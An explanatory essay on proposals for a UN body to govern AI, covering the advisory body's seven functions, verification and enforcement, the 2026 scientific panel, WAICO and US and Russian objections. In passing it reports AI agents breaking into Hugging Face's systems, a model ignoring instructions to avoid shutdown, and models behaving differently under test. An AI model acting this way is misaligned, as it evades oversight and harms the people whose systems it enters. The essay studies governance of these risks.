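# A United Nations body for AI: the options, from horizon scanning to inspection and enforcement, and when a stronger one might be needed

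## The UN advisory body and its seven functions for governing AI

A company can train an AI model in one country and sell access to it in a hundred others, but each country's laws stop at its border. Since 2023, governments, scientists and AI developers have argued about whether the United Nations (UN) should have a body to deal with this, and how much power it should have. Some proposals would limit the body to horizon scanning, which means regular, organised monitoring for new risks before they cause harm. Others would model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and would also penalise governments that break the rules.

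Much of the argument uses the vocabulary of the UN AI Advisory Body, a group of experts. Its interim report to the UN Secretary-General, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), sets out seven functions that international institutions should perform, whichever institutions those turn out to be. The functions range from collecting and sharing evidence, which is the easiest, to setting binding rules and checking whether states keep them, which is the hardest. The final report, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), came out in September 2024 and advised against a new agency for the time being. Since then, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission have called for exploring a new institution, and the Security Council met on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) in September 2026.

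### Who may do what at the UN

The UN's main organs have very different powers. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 Member States has one vote. Under Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, the Assembly may discuss almost any subject and make recommendations, which states are free to ignore. It also controls the UN budget and may set up subsidiary organs. It can therefore vote to create and fund an expert panel or a yearly conference on AI without a new treaty, but it cannot order a state to let the panel's experts into a laboratory. Still, according to *Soft law*, an entry in an online guide to humanitarian law, a precisely worded recommendation can have an impact even without legal force.

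The Security Council has fifteen members, and under Article 25 all Member States agree to carry out its decisions. It can cut off trade and communications with a state, or authorise force, but only after finding a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Any such decision needs nine votes, and each of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against. The veto does not apply to procedural questions, so the Council can hold a meeting on AI over a permanent member's objection. A permanent member can veto sanctions even when it is the intended target, because the Charter obliges a party to a dispute to abstain only in votes on peaceful settlement. The United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, both have a veto.

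The Secretariat, which consists of the Secretary-General and the UN's staff, serves both the Assembly and the Council and does not take instructions from any government. The Secretary-General can warn the Council of a threat to peace, commission advice and publish reports, but does not make rules for states.

Agencies are more independent of the UN than the phrase "UN agency" suggests. The UN's overview of its system describes the specialized agencies as autonomous organisations with their own leadership and budgets. States create each one by an agreement among themselves, and a separate agreement then links it to the UN. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which develops standards for air transport, is one of these. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons belong to a separate category, "related organizations", and a UN chart shows both reporting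 to the Security Council as well as the General Assembly. In every case, the agency has only the powers that its treaty gives it, and only over the states that have joined. An AI agency with inspectors would therefore need a treaty that the main AI powers were willing to ratify. The only alternative would be for the Security Council to impose inspections on a particular state, which any of its permanent members could veto.

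### The advisory body and its method

Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023 for twelve months, with Carme Artigas and James Manyika as co-chairs. The UN says it chose the body's 39 members, who came from 33 countries, from more than 2,000 nominations across government, business, civil society and research. They served in a personal capacity, so their conclusions did not bind their governments or employers. The members published an interim report on 21 December 2023 and consulted on it for much of 2024 before writing the final one. Both reports note that the text represents a majority consensus and that no member has to endorse every point.

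The terms of reference asked for a high-level analysis of options first. A second report could then cover "the functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency. The advisory body kept to that order and called its approach "form follows function", meaning that it would decide what work needed doing before deciding what sort of institution should do it. Starting with "an IAEA for AI" assumes that AI poses roughly the same problems as uranium, and the members thought AI's uses were too varied for an exact copy of any existing institution. They reviewed eleven organisations with a technological side, from the IAEA to the body that coordinates internet domain names, and compared nine existing AI initiatives, including the EU's AI Act and China's interim measures for AI services, to see what was missing.

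The members did not follow the rule completely. In the interim report's guiding principles, which come before the discussion of functions, they wrote that new coordinating and supervisory functions "should be entrusted to a new organizational structure". A few pages later they left open whether single institutions or a network should carry out the functions. So some new structure was part of the plan from the start, but its form was still undecided.

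Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) raised a more awkward objection in *AI Global Governance*, a draft study for two civil-society organisations. They noted that the advisory body had named existing institutions as sources of inspiration without analysing how well they work. That matters because a precedent is useful only if the institution did the job in question. They examined seventeen such mechanisms, using mostly public documents and a few interviews, and concluded that scientific research, risk monitoring and coordination should come first. They thought states and others had yet to build enough consensus for the remaining functions.

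### The seven functions

The first function is to assess regularly where AI is heading. The advisory body found that nobody was doing this with authority in 2023. Its three subfunctions are scientific assessment, horizon scanning and risk classification. The advisory body wanted independent experts to report to policymakers "say every six months", with arrangements for access to information inside companies. It also proposed an observatory to coordinate research on AI's effects on work, education, health and peace. The model for this function is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises what is known about climate change for governments but publishes its full assessments years apart.

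The next function is interoperability, which means that countries' AI rules can differ but still fit together. Countries write these rules separately, so a developer that satisfies one regulator may have to start again with another. The advisory body proposed a Global AI Governance Framework, which states would endorse at the UN, and a coordinating body to harmonise policies and spread good practice, such as human rights impact assessments, which study whose rights a system could harm. The advisory body offered no single model for this function, but it named UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), another UN agency, as having forums that could do some of the work. The subfunctions are inclusive participation, convening and international learning, international coordination, and the harmonisation of policies and norms.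 The advisory body added that the framework might need an international agreement, which would make it harder to set up than a forum.

Standards are narrower than policies. They set a common way to test a model, for example, or to measure how much electricity and water AI consumes. There are clear precedents in ICAO for aviation, the International Maritime Organization for shipping and the ITU for telecommunications. The advisory body suggested linking the AI safety institutes that several governments were then setting up, so that each would not invent its own framework. It also warned against letting technical compatibility get ahead of agreement on norms. This function has only one subfunction, standard setting.

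The function of beneficial use covers what developers need, especially in poorer countries. The advisory body's examples include common standards for labelling and testing data, protocols for exchanging data across borders, rules on liability and ways to settle disputes. With these, a start-up could test and sell its product abroad. The body drew on two organisations in finance that help strangers in different countries do business. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering and has its members review one another, and SWIFT runs the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. The subfunctions are access to benefits, capacity building (training people and strengthening public institutions) and standard setting, which also appears under an earlier function.

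Sharing resources is a separate function because agreeing on rules does not provide them. Training a model takes data, skilled people and compute, meaning chips and the computing work they do, and in 2023 only rich states and large technology companies had enough of them. The advisory body wanted a mechanism that would give independent researchers, social entrepreneurs and civil society access to all of these for work on the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's targets in areas such as poverty, health and education. The function has one subfunction, joint research and development. The body looked to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and to similar collaborations in molecular biology and nuclear fusion, but wanted the facilities spread across regions. It also cited the IAEA, which helps members use nuclear technology peacefully in addition to its other work. Canales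 and colleagues rated CERN well as a research model because its decisions are insulated from any particular government or company, but faulted it for giving civil society no way to take part in them.

Another function is to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses. Its subfunctions are enforcement, and stabilisation and response. The advisory body cited AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and bots that damage markets and public institutions. It also did not rule out "rogue AI escaping control". The body called for a global capability to notice such threats and respond quickly. It borrowed from the IAEA's arrangements for mutual reassurance on nuclear safety, the World Health Organization's surveillance of disease, and central banking. In central banking, "macro-prudential" supervisors watch the stability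 of the whole financial system as well as the health of single banks, and a "techno-prudential" counterpart would do the same for AI.

The last function is compliance and accountability based on norms, which are shared expectations about conduct that may or may not be law. It includes norm elaboration, monitoring and verification. The members wrote that they "cannot rule out" a need for legally binding norms and enforcement. Their press release of the same day (UN AI Advisory Body, 2023) listed "developing binding accountability norms" among the functions without that caveat. The models for this function are mild. States examine each other's human rights records in the Universal Periodic Review, countries report on their progress towards the SDGs, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) helps to settle trade disputes.

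### Hardness

The interim report has a figure in which the seven functions rise along an axis with the label "institutional 'hardness'". The advisory body gave no definition. Judging by the order, hardness means how much authority a function needs and how difficult it is to institutionalise, that is, to turn into a permanent arrangement with staff and rules. The labels in the figure differ somewhat from the names in the text:

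| Function in the text | Label in the figure, from softest to hardest |
|---|---|
| Assessment | Horizon scanning, building scientific consensus |
| Interoperability | Interoperability (horizontal) and alignment (vertical) with norms |
| Standards | Mediating standards, safety and risk management frameworks |
| Beneficial use | Facilitation of development and use, liability regimes, cross-border model training and testing |
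| Shared resources | International collaboration on data, compute and talent to solve SDGs |
| Risk monitoring and emergency response | Reporting and peer review |
| Compliance | Norm elaboration, compliance and accountability |

In the interoperability label, "horizontal" refers to the fit between different countries' rules, and "vertical" to the fit between those rules and international norms. The label for risk monitoring is surprising because it mentions peer review, in which governments comment on each other's reports, as they do in the Universal Periodic Review. Peer review is much gentler than emergency response, which the figure leaves out.

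The axis ranks the functions but doesn't show how far apart they are, so moving from standards to shared resources could be a small step or a large one. The largest step seems to come near the top. An assessment of the science can begin without international treaty obligations, but according to the final report, people who commented on the interim report told the advisory body that the "harder" functions, including verification and enforcement, would need such obligations first.

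### Fifteen subfunctions and how long they would take

The advisory body also broke the functions down into fifteen narrower tasks and estimated the time each would take to institutionalise.

| Subfunction | What it involves | Function in the text | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific assessment | Public review of AI policies, at least every six months | Assessment | 6–12 months |
| 2. Horizon scanning | Report on risks that cross borders | Assessment | 6–12 months |
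| 3. Risk classification | Rating models from "untenable" to low or no risk | Assessment | 6–12 months |
| 4. Access to benefits | Fair access to AI technology | Beneficial use | 12–24 months |
| 5. Capacity building | Help with technology, businesses and regulation | Beneficial use | 12–24 months |
| 6. Joint R&D | Common research for those without AI tools | Shared resources | 12–24 months |
| 7. Inclusive participation | A voice for all countries and groups | Interoperability | 6–12 months |
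| 8. Convening, international learning | Regular meetings, shared vocabulary | Interoperability | 6–12 months |
| 9. International coordination | Less overlap between existing bodies | Interoperability | 6–12 months |
| 10. Policy harmonisation, norm alignment | Bringing laws and methods closer together | Interoperability | 12–24 months |
| 11. Standard setting | Global consensus on standards for AI use | Standards; beneficial use | 12–24 months |
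| 12. Norm elaboration | Negotiating voluntary or binding frameworks | Compliance | 24–36 months |
| 13. Enforcement | Mutual reassurance, dispute resolution, liability | Risk monitoring and emergency response | More than 36 months |
| 14. Stabilisation and response | Emergency capacity, off-switches | Risk monitoring and emergency response | More than 36 months |
| 15. Monitoring and verification | Checks that AI complies with international law | Compliance | More than 36 months |

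The six tasks with the shortest estimate need only information and willing participants. If a government stays away from a meeting or declines to contribute to a horizon-scanning report, the others can go ahead without it. The five tasks estimated to take 12 to 24 months also require somebody to pay for training and computers, or to change domestic rules to match an agreed standard. Norm elaboration, in which states negotiate obligations that may limit what they can do later, is estimated to take two to three years.

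The three slowest tasks would require states to give up secrecy or freedom of action. Verification lets outsiders see how a state or its companies design and use AI. Off-switches give other parties some say in whether a system keeps running. The description of enforcement includes information-sharing mechanisms "that respect commercial and national security information", which is the information governments and companies would be most reluctant to share.

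Risk classification fits the pattern least well. The advisory body listed it as a quick task, but also said in its interim report that researchers and governance bodies struggle to examine proprietary models and data. Experts could rate models from public material within a year. A rating based on developers' unpublished information would need their cooperation, which makes it more like the slow tasks.

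The estimates are rough. The original lists them under the heading "possible timeframe", gives no method for them, and sets no upper limit on "more than 36 months". It is also unclear whether the periods overlap. There must be an obligation before anyone can verify compliance with it. If states first spent two to three years negotiating a norm and only then began building the means to check it, the two stages would take at least five years.

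The text and table match only loosely, as the third column shows. Enforcement comes under the function on risks and emergencies, although enforcing a rule and responding to an emergency are different jobs. The description of enforcement includes dispute resolution, which the text discusses under compliance, with the WTO as the example. Monitoring and verification comes under compliance, and the text cites it in a sentence about states reporting on themselves. The function whose title begins "Monitor risks" does not mention it. Scientific assessment, judging by its description, is a review of policies. The figure and table are also inconsistent about what is hardest. Compliance is at the top of the hardness scale, but it includes norm elaboration, which the members expected to take less time than anything under risk monitoring. The broad ordering still holds, but two people who both favour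 "the monitoring function" may want quite different institutions.

### Monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement

Most of the disagreement about a stronger body is over four powers, which a restaurant example can distinguish. Suppose a city requires restaurants to keep their fridges below 5°C.

Monitoring is the continuous collection of information, as when a thermometer records the temperature every minute. For AI, the information might concern models, developers or the computing sites where models run. Monitoring need not involve any rule; a city could log fridge temperatures for years just to find out how warm kitchens get in summer.

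Reporting is a duty to tell someone. An owner, for example, must send the fridge's temperature log to the health office each month, or telephone when the fridge breaks down. Similarly, a company could have to report a serious AI incident to its government, or a government to an international body. The weakness is that the party with something to hide writes the report. The fridge's owner can leave out a bad week, or put the thermometer at the back of the bottom shelf, where the air is coldest.

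Verification means checking a party using evidence it does not control. *Verification and implementation*, a chapter in an online course on arms control, distinguishes several types of inspection. A baseline inspection records what is there at the start, routine inspections follow a schedule, and a challenge inspection takes place at short notice because somebody suspects a breach. Evidence can also come from satellites or seismic sensors, without anyone entering the site.

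Enforcement is what the city does about a violation, such as fining the owner or closing the kitchen. If an inspector is excellent at her job but has no power to do either, the city learns about every warm fridge and diners go on falling ill.

Between states, different parties may hold these powers, or nobody may. UNIDIR (2019), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes arms control treaties under which each side monitored the other by satellite, and eventually also through data exchanges and on-site inspections, and decided for itself whether the other was complying. The treaties set up bodies for consultation, but no independent organisation to collect the data, settle disputes and enforce the result.

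An international agency's inspectors normally need a state's consent, given through a treaty, before they can enter, whereas a city's inspector can enter any restaurant because the city's law applies to all of them. A state can also consent to some powers and refuse others. For example, governments could agree to report serious AI incidents to a UN office but refuse to let anyone inspect a data centre.

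## The case for a light UN role: scientific assessment and dialogue, but no agency

An AI agency with inspectors would need the consent of the states it inspects. In September 2024 the UN AI Advisory Body judged that governments were not ready to give that consent. The body described what such an agency could do, but recommended something much smaller.

### Why the advisory body did not recommend an agency

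Part of the argument is political. After more than 40 consultations and briefings with governments, UN bodies and others, the members concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers. They also found little support among Member States for an expensive new organisation. So they asked what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. That ruled out a treaty organisation, because they had earlier estimated that setting up verification would take more than three years.

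The rest of the argument concerns the technology. Under the IAEA's bargain, countries get help with nuclear energy, medicine and agriculture, and in return guarantee that they will not turn the technology into weapons. Inspectors can check that guarantee because nuclear work involves specific materials and well-defined processes, and because governments control much of the equipment. AI is harder to check because the term covers a huge range of software, and because companies as well as states hold the most powerful systems. The members also expected weapons built with AI to be neither expensive nor difficult to hide. They thought the aviation and shipping agencies were imperfect templates too, because the same general-purpose AI model can do civilian and military work, whereas a regulator can tell an airliner from a bomber.

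Two financial bodies that work without a treaty offer a lighter precedent. The G20 governments created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to watch for risks to the financial system. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards on money laundering, and countries that ignore them damage their reputations.

The point about materials is the weakest part of this case. In the same report, the members called compute one of the biggest barriers to entry and noted that no developing country hosted any of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), by July 2026 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China had 15%. Training a frontier model depends on scarce equipment in a few places. The contrast with uranium does hold for copying and running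 a finished model, which takes far less equipment.

Small mechanisms can start at once because they need no treaty, and an office inside the Secretariat can use existing budgets and procedures. They also reach every country. The advisory body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including a G7 statement and the declarations of two AI safety summits. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none. A small club might write rules faster, but most of the world would have no say in them. The body's members did not present the light approach as permanent. They wrote that the calculation would change if the risks became more acute.

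"Governing AI for Humanity", the 2024 report of the UN's advisory body on AI, made seven recommendations. A scientific panel would report every year on AI's capabilities and risks, and governments would discuss its work at a policy dialogue twice a year. An exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards for evaluating AI systems. Poorer countries would benefit from a network of training centres, a global fund for computing and data, and a framework for sharing training data across borders. A small AI office in the Secretariat would report to the Secretary-General, borrow staff from other UN bodies and coordinate the other six proposals.

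### What the General Assembly set up

Governments agreed to the panel and the dialogue that same month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy. They did not settle the details until 26 August 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, resolution 79/325, the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of both bodies.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes the members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot apply. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, Secretary-General António Guterres said he had chosen the 40 from more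 than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. The United States objected, partly because it thought the selection lacked transparency, but the Assembly voted to appoint them. Their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, writing for the UN Information Center in Washington. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

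The panel's mandate is narrow. Each year it must produce one summary of existing research that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it may add thematic briefs when it sees fit. So it can tell governments that current tests of a model's safety are unreliable, but it cannot tell them to ban the model. According to *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), the panel will not set rules or enforce standards. Its remit also excludes military AI, an awkward limit given that the advisory body had rejected the aviation model precisely because civilian and military AI are so hard to separate.

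Governments also limited the role of the UN's own staff. According to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, they wanted UN staff to provide only administrative and logistical help, and did not want any single office to run the secretariat. The analysis attributes this to competition among UN entities for mandates and a shrinking pot of donor money. The result is looser than the AI office the advisory body had in mind. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates a secretariat that includes people from the ITU and UNESCO. Funding comes from existing budgets and voluntary donations, which the UN must make public.

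The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before the Global Dialogue opened. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety. Its central warning, according to its web page, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Its first thematic brief, published on 21 September, covered a breach in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

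The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. Under the resolution, it meets once a year for at most two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and is open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. The programme listed in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* scheduled an hour for the panel's report, then speeches from governments and other participants, then thematic sessions. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reported delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) counted more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*.

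Nearly every country attended the Dialogue, including many that belonged to none of the earlier initiatives. It produced a summary by the co-chairs, which is not binding. The main themes were the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, human rights, the protection of children, and cooperation. The advisory body had also wanted governments to use the Dialogue to voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents, but incidents are not among the seven subjects the Assembly listed for it, which range from human rights to open-source software.

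For the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, the co-chairs must also consult governments and try to agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

### How scattered evidence becomes a shared finding

Horizon scanning starts with observations that nobody has compared. For example, a company might disclose a security breach, a university team might publish a laboratory test in which a model ignores its instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and another group might find that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A government that hears about only one of these can dismiss it as a curiosity, and most governments lack the staff to find and compare all three.

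The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does no experiments of its own, so its first task is to collect what others have found. It then has to define its terms, because researchers in different places use the same word for different things. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's press release for the September brief, defines loss of control as the lack of any dependable way for people to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. With a definition like that, people in Nairobi and Seoul can ask whether the same event counts as loss of control.

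The panel next compared the Hugging Face breach with wider research on AI agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and judged that the behaviour was not isolated. Members must then separate what the evidence demonstrates from what it suggests about the future. The brief discusses what happened in 2026 separately from how the same mechanisms could cause worse trouble in more capable agents. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, Bengio told reporters at the launch that experts still disagree about what they can plausibly extrapolate. Mixing findings with projections in a document meant for every government would give sceptics an easy reason to reject both.

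Finally, the 40 members have to agree on a text. As in the advisory body, no member has to endorse every point, and their remit includes recording scientific disagreement as well as agreement. The UN says all Member States receive the assessments simultaneously. By this stage, experts from China, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, among others, have considered each finding. A government can still reject a finding, but it cannot easily dismiss it as a rival's propaganda or a company's marketing.

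Whether governments share the finding is less certain, because the AI panel's findings need no approval from governments or the UN. In the IPCC, the climate panel on which the AI panel is modelled, governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line, in sessions that can last for days. This is slow and gives governments a chance to soften conclusions they dislike, but they cannot easily disown a text that their own delegates accepted. While states were still negotiating the AI panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at the University of Oxford, proposed pairing a committee of experts with an advisory council of 40 Member States, to combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy. The Assembly created the expert panel without the council. It gave itself the right to hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year, which is much weaker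 than approving the text.

### China, the Global South and the organisation in Shanghai

Of the two countries with the leading AI developers, only China supports governance centred on the UN. The US government has refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies. Many developing countries also want a UN role, though often for reasons that have little to do with frontier risks. In interviews before the Geneva meeting, published in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), Tammsaar said these countries feared falling so far behind that they could never catch up, and López pointed out that some still struggle with connectivity. In its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress on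 commitments that governments had already made.

A health ministry with few computers and no AI specialists would benefit more from training and access to AI than from inspections of Californian data centres, which would address other people's problems. Such ministries therefore have a reason to support a light UN role, but would need to be persuaded to support an inspectorate.

China has built an organisation around that demand. On 16 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva meeting opened, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. Brazil was there too, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país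 a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). The next day, Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, and promised cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

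WAICO is not a UN agency, though its members commit themselves to the purposes of the UN Charter, and the Russian business site Клерк.ру, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, describes the UN as its central platform. WAICO's tasks are to help countries exchange experience and technology, align their national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and use AI in industry and medicine. None of these tasks resembles inspection, and in the interim report's terms they are soft functions. But China has given them a more formal structure than the UN's own bodies have, with a treaty and a headquarters.

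WAICO is not yet fully operational. The number of signatories has risen to 38. China became the first of them to ratify the agreement in early November, when EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that WAICO was still preparing to start work. The Russian government accepted the agreement later that month. No G7 country or EU member state signed in July, according to The Business Times' *Waico*, and many in the West regard the initiative as a show.

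WAICO could do work that the advisory body wanted its capacity network and global fund to do, and Guterres, who attended the signing, called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023. But the advisory body warned against splitting the world into incompatible AI regimes, and an organisation without the G7 or the EU is a step in that direction. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and is the depositary of its treaty, so governments that rely on WAICO for training may hesitate to criticise Chinese developers. Countries can belong to WAICO and still take part in the UN Dialogue, so the split is only a risk so far.

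### Access, speed and the climate comparison

The most damaging objection to a light UN role is that the panel has no right to see an unreleased model, read an internal safety test or interview a company's staff. Anyone with the training can check the temperature records and satellite data used in climate science, but much of the important evidence about AI is held by a few firms. This gap in access is also growing. The panel noted in July that leading developers had begun to restrict deployment of models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds. Governments most need to know about these models, and outside researchers have the least chance to study them.

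Defenders of the light approach can answer that a good deal of information comes out anyway. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, as Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* recounts, and the panel could then examine it. Governments with AI safety institutes can share what those institutes learn. After the brief came out, Guterres encouraged experts from frontier labs and safety institutes to engage further, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The panel already has some industry knowledge, since one member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. The advisory body also hoped that a UN panel would be a "safe harbour" where researchers from rival countries and companies could speak freely.

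These replies work only for what companies choose to reveal or what national law makes them reveal. If a company kept a dangerous result to itself, the panel would have no way of knowing it existed. Only a duty to report could fix that, and neither the panel nor the Dialogue can create one.

The other main objection is that assessments modelled on the IPCC's climate reports take too long. The IPCC has completed six full assessments since 1990, the last in 2023. In July the UN's AI panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, that length would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. An IPCC-style cycle would be far too slow, and even a yearly report would describe systems that have since changed.

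The panel has so far been much quicker than the IPCC, in large part because it skips government approval. It published its preliminary report less than five months after its members' term began, and its first brief less than three months after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It plans to keep updating its findings. Its speed is of limited help, though, because it can synthesise research only after somebody has done it. The members call this an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, acting may be too late. The first brief explained something that had already surprised people, although the advisory body had claimed that continued assessment and dialogue "would ensure that the world is not surprised".

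Governments are now slower than the panel. The panel can issue a brief at any time, but the Dialogue that is supposed to discuss its work meets for two days a year, so the September brief won't get its first full discussion there until May 2027. The IPCC's history is also discouraging. Its reports gave climate negotiators a common account of the problem, which the advisory body rightly counts as an achievement, but global emissions kept rising for decades while governments argued about who should cut them.

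## The case against any global body: national rules and direct deals between powers

The United States objected to the UN's scientific panel, which can only write reports, and it flatly rejects any body that could make or enforce rules. It wants each country to write its own AI laws, and it prefers to deal with China directly. Russia also wants AI to be controlled at the national level, though for different reasons.

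### The US position

President Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He also renamed the technology "superintelligence", or SI, and US officials now use that term where most other governments say AI. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people.

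Trump argued that the warnings are exaggerated, saying that the people who once predicted disaster from global warming now predict that AI will kill everyone (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). This criticizes the people giving the warnings but doesn't address the evidence in the panel's brief of the day before, which dealt with a breach that had already happened. He also argued from competition, saying that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution (Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). A common limit on the most capable models would restrict the leader most, so a government that believes it is ahead has an obvious interest in refusing one.

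Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a more careful case to the Security Council the next day. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he said, and he advised other governments to do the same for their own people. He added that "a global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. Kratsios accepted international talks but said they "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

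The worry about drift has some basis, since the UN's advisory body presented its light recommendations as provisional. In September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's launch, the United States came out against all multilateral AI governance initiatives, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026, Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

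The strongest argument against a global body is about accountability. A voter in Ohio who dislikes an American AI law can help vote out the people who passed it, but could not vote out the people who run an inspectorate in Geneva. Citizens of states without free elections can't vote out their own rulers either, but a global agency would hardly give them that power.

Still, the US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so senators would vote before any inspector entered an American laboratory. The accountability argument is much stronger against an agency that could keep writing new binding rules after states joined than against one that checked a fixed list.

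It also assumes that legislatures will act. Trump has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulations, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Kratsios described three government measures to the Council, none of them a new law: working with frontier developers on testing, setting up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities, and clarifying existing law-enforcement powers.

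### Russia's objection to the Council

Alexander Repkin, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, told the same meeting that human control over AI matters but that states decide at the national level what form it takes. With weapons, he said, a state can limit the types of target a system may attack, restrict where and for how long it operates, or make sure that people can switch it off. He also objected to the Security Council as a forum. According to RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, he argued that Western states predominate there and would use it to impose a self-serving approach that protects their lead in AI, while Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats to be heard.

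Russia does not oppose all talks, but Repkin wanted them to be open to every state, held between governments and based on consensus. He preferred specialised forums, such as the expert group in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which agreed a report in early September that included a working definition of them. Russia also acknowledges the danger. In September 2025 another Russian diplomat, Dmitry Polyansky, warned the Council that an AI race between rivals could bring existential risks, according to TASS's *Russia's permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*.

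Consensus appeals to Russia because it lets any single state block a decision. Repkin fears a UN body that would protect the American lead, while Trump fears one that would erode it. The same body couldn't do both, but either fear could be right, depending on how the body is designed.

### Concentrated power and capture

A global regulator that could license or forbid AI models would decide which models anyone on Earth may build. If it made a bad rule, no country would be free to show that another rule worked better. Mistakes by national regulators do less damage, since other countries can watch the results and avoid copying them. This is a serious argument even for people who trust the UN's intentions, because it depends only on regulators making mistakes.

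But power over AI is already concentrated in the United States and China. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, told the Council that concentration of power, like catastrophic misuse and loss of control, was a threat that calls for international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). How much power a new body would add depends on its design. The scientific panel has almost no power. The IAEA can inspect a state but has to leave sanctions to the Security Council, where the veto applies. A body like the IAEA would concentrate much less power than a licensing authority.

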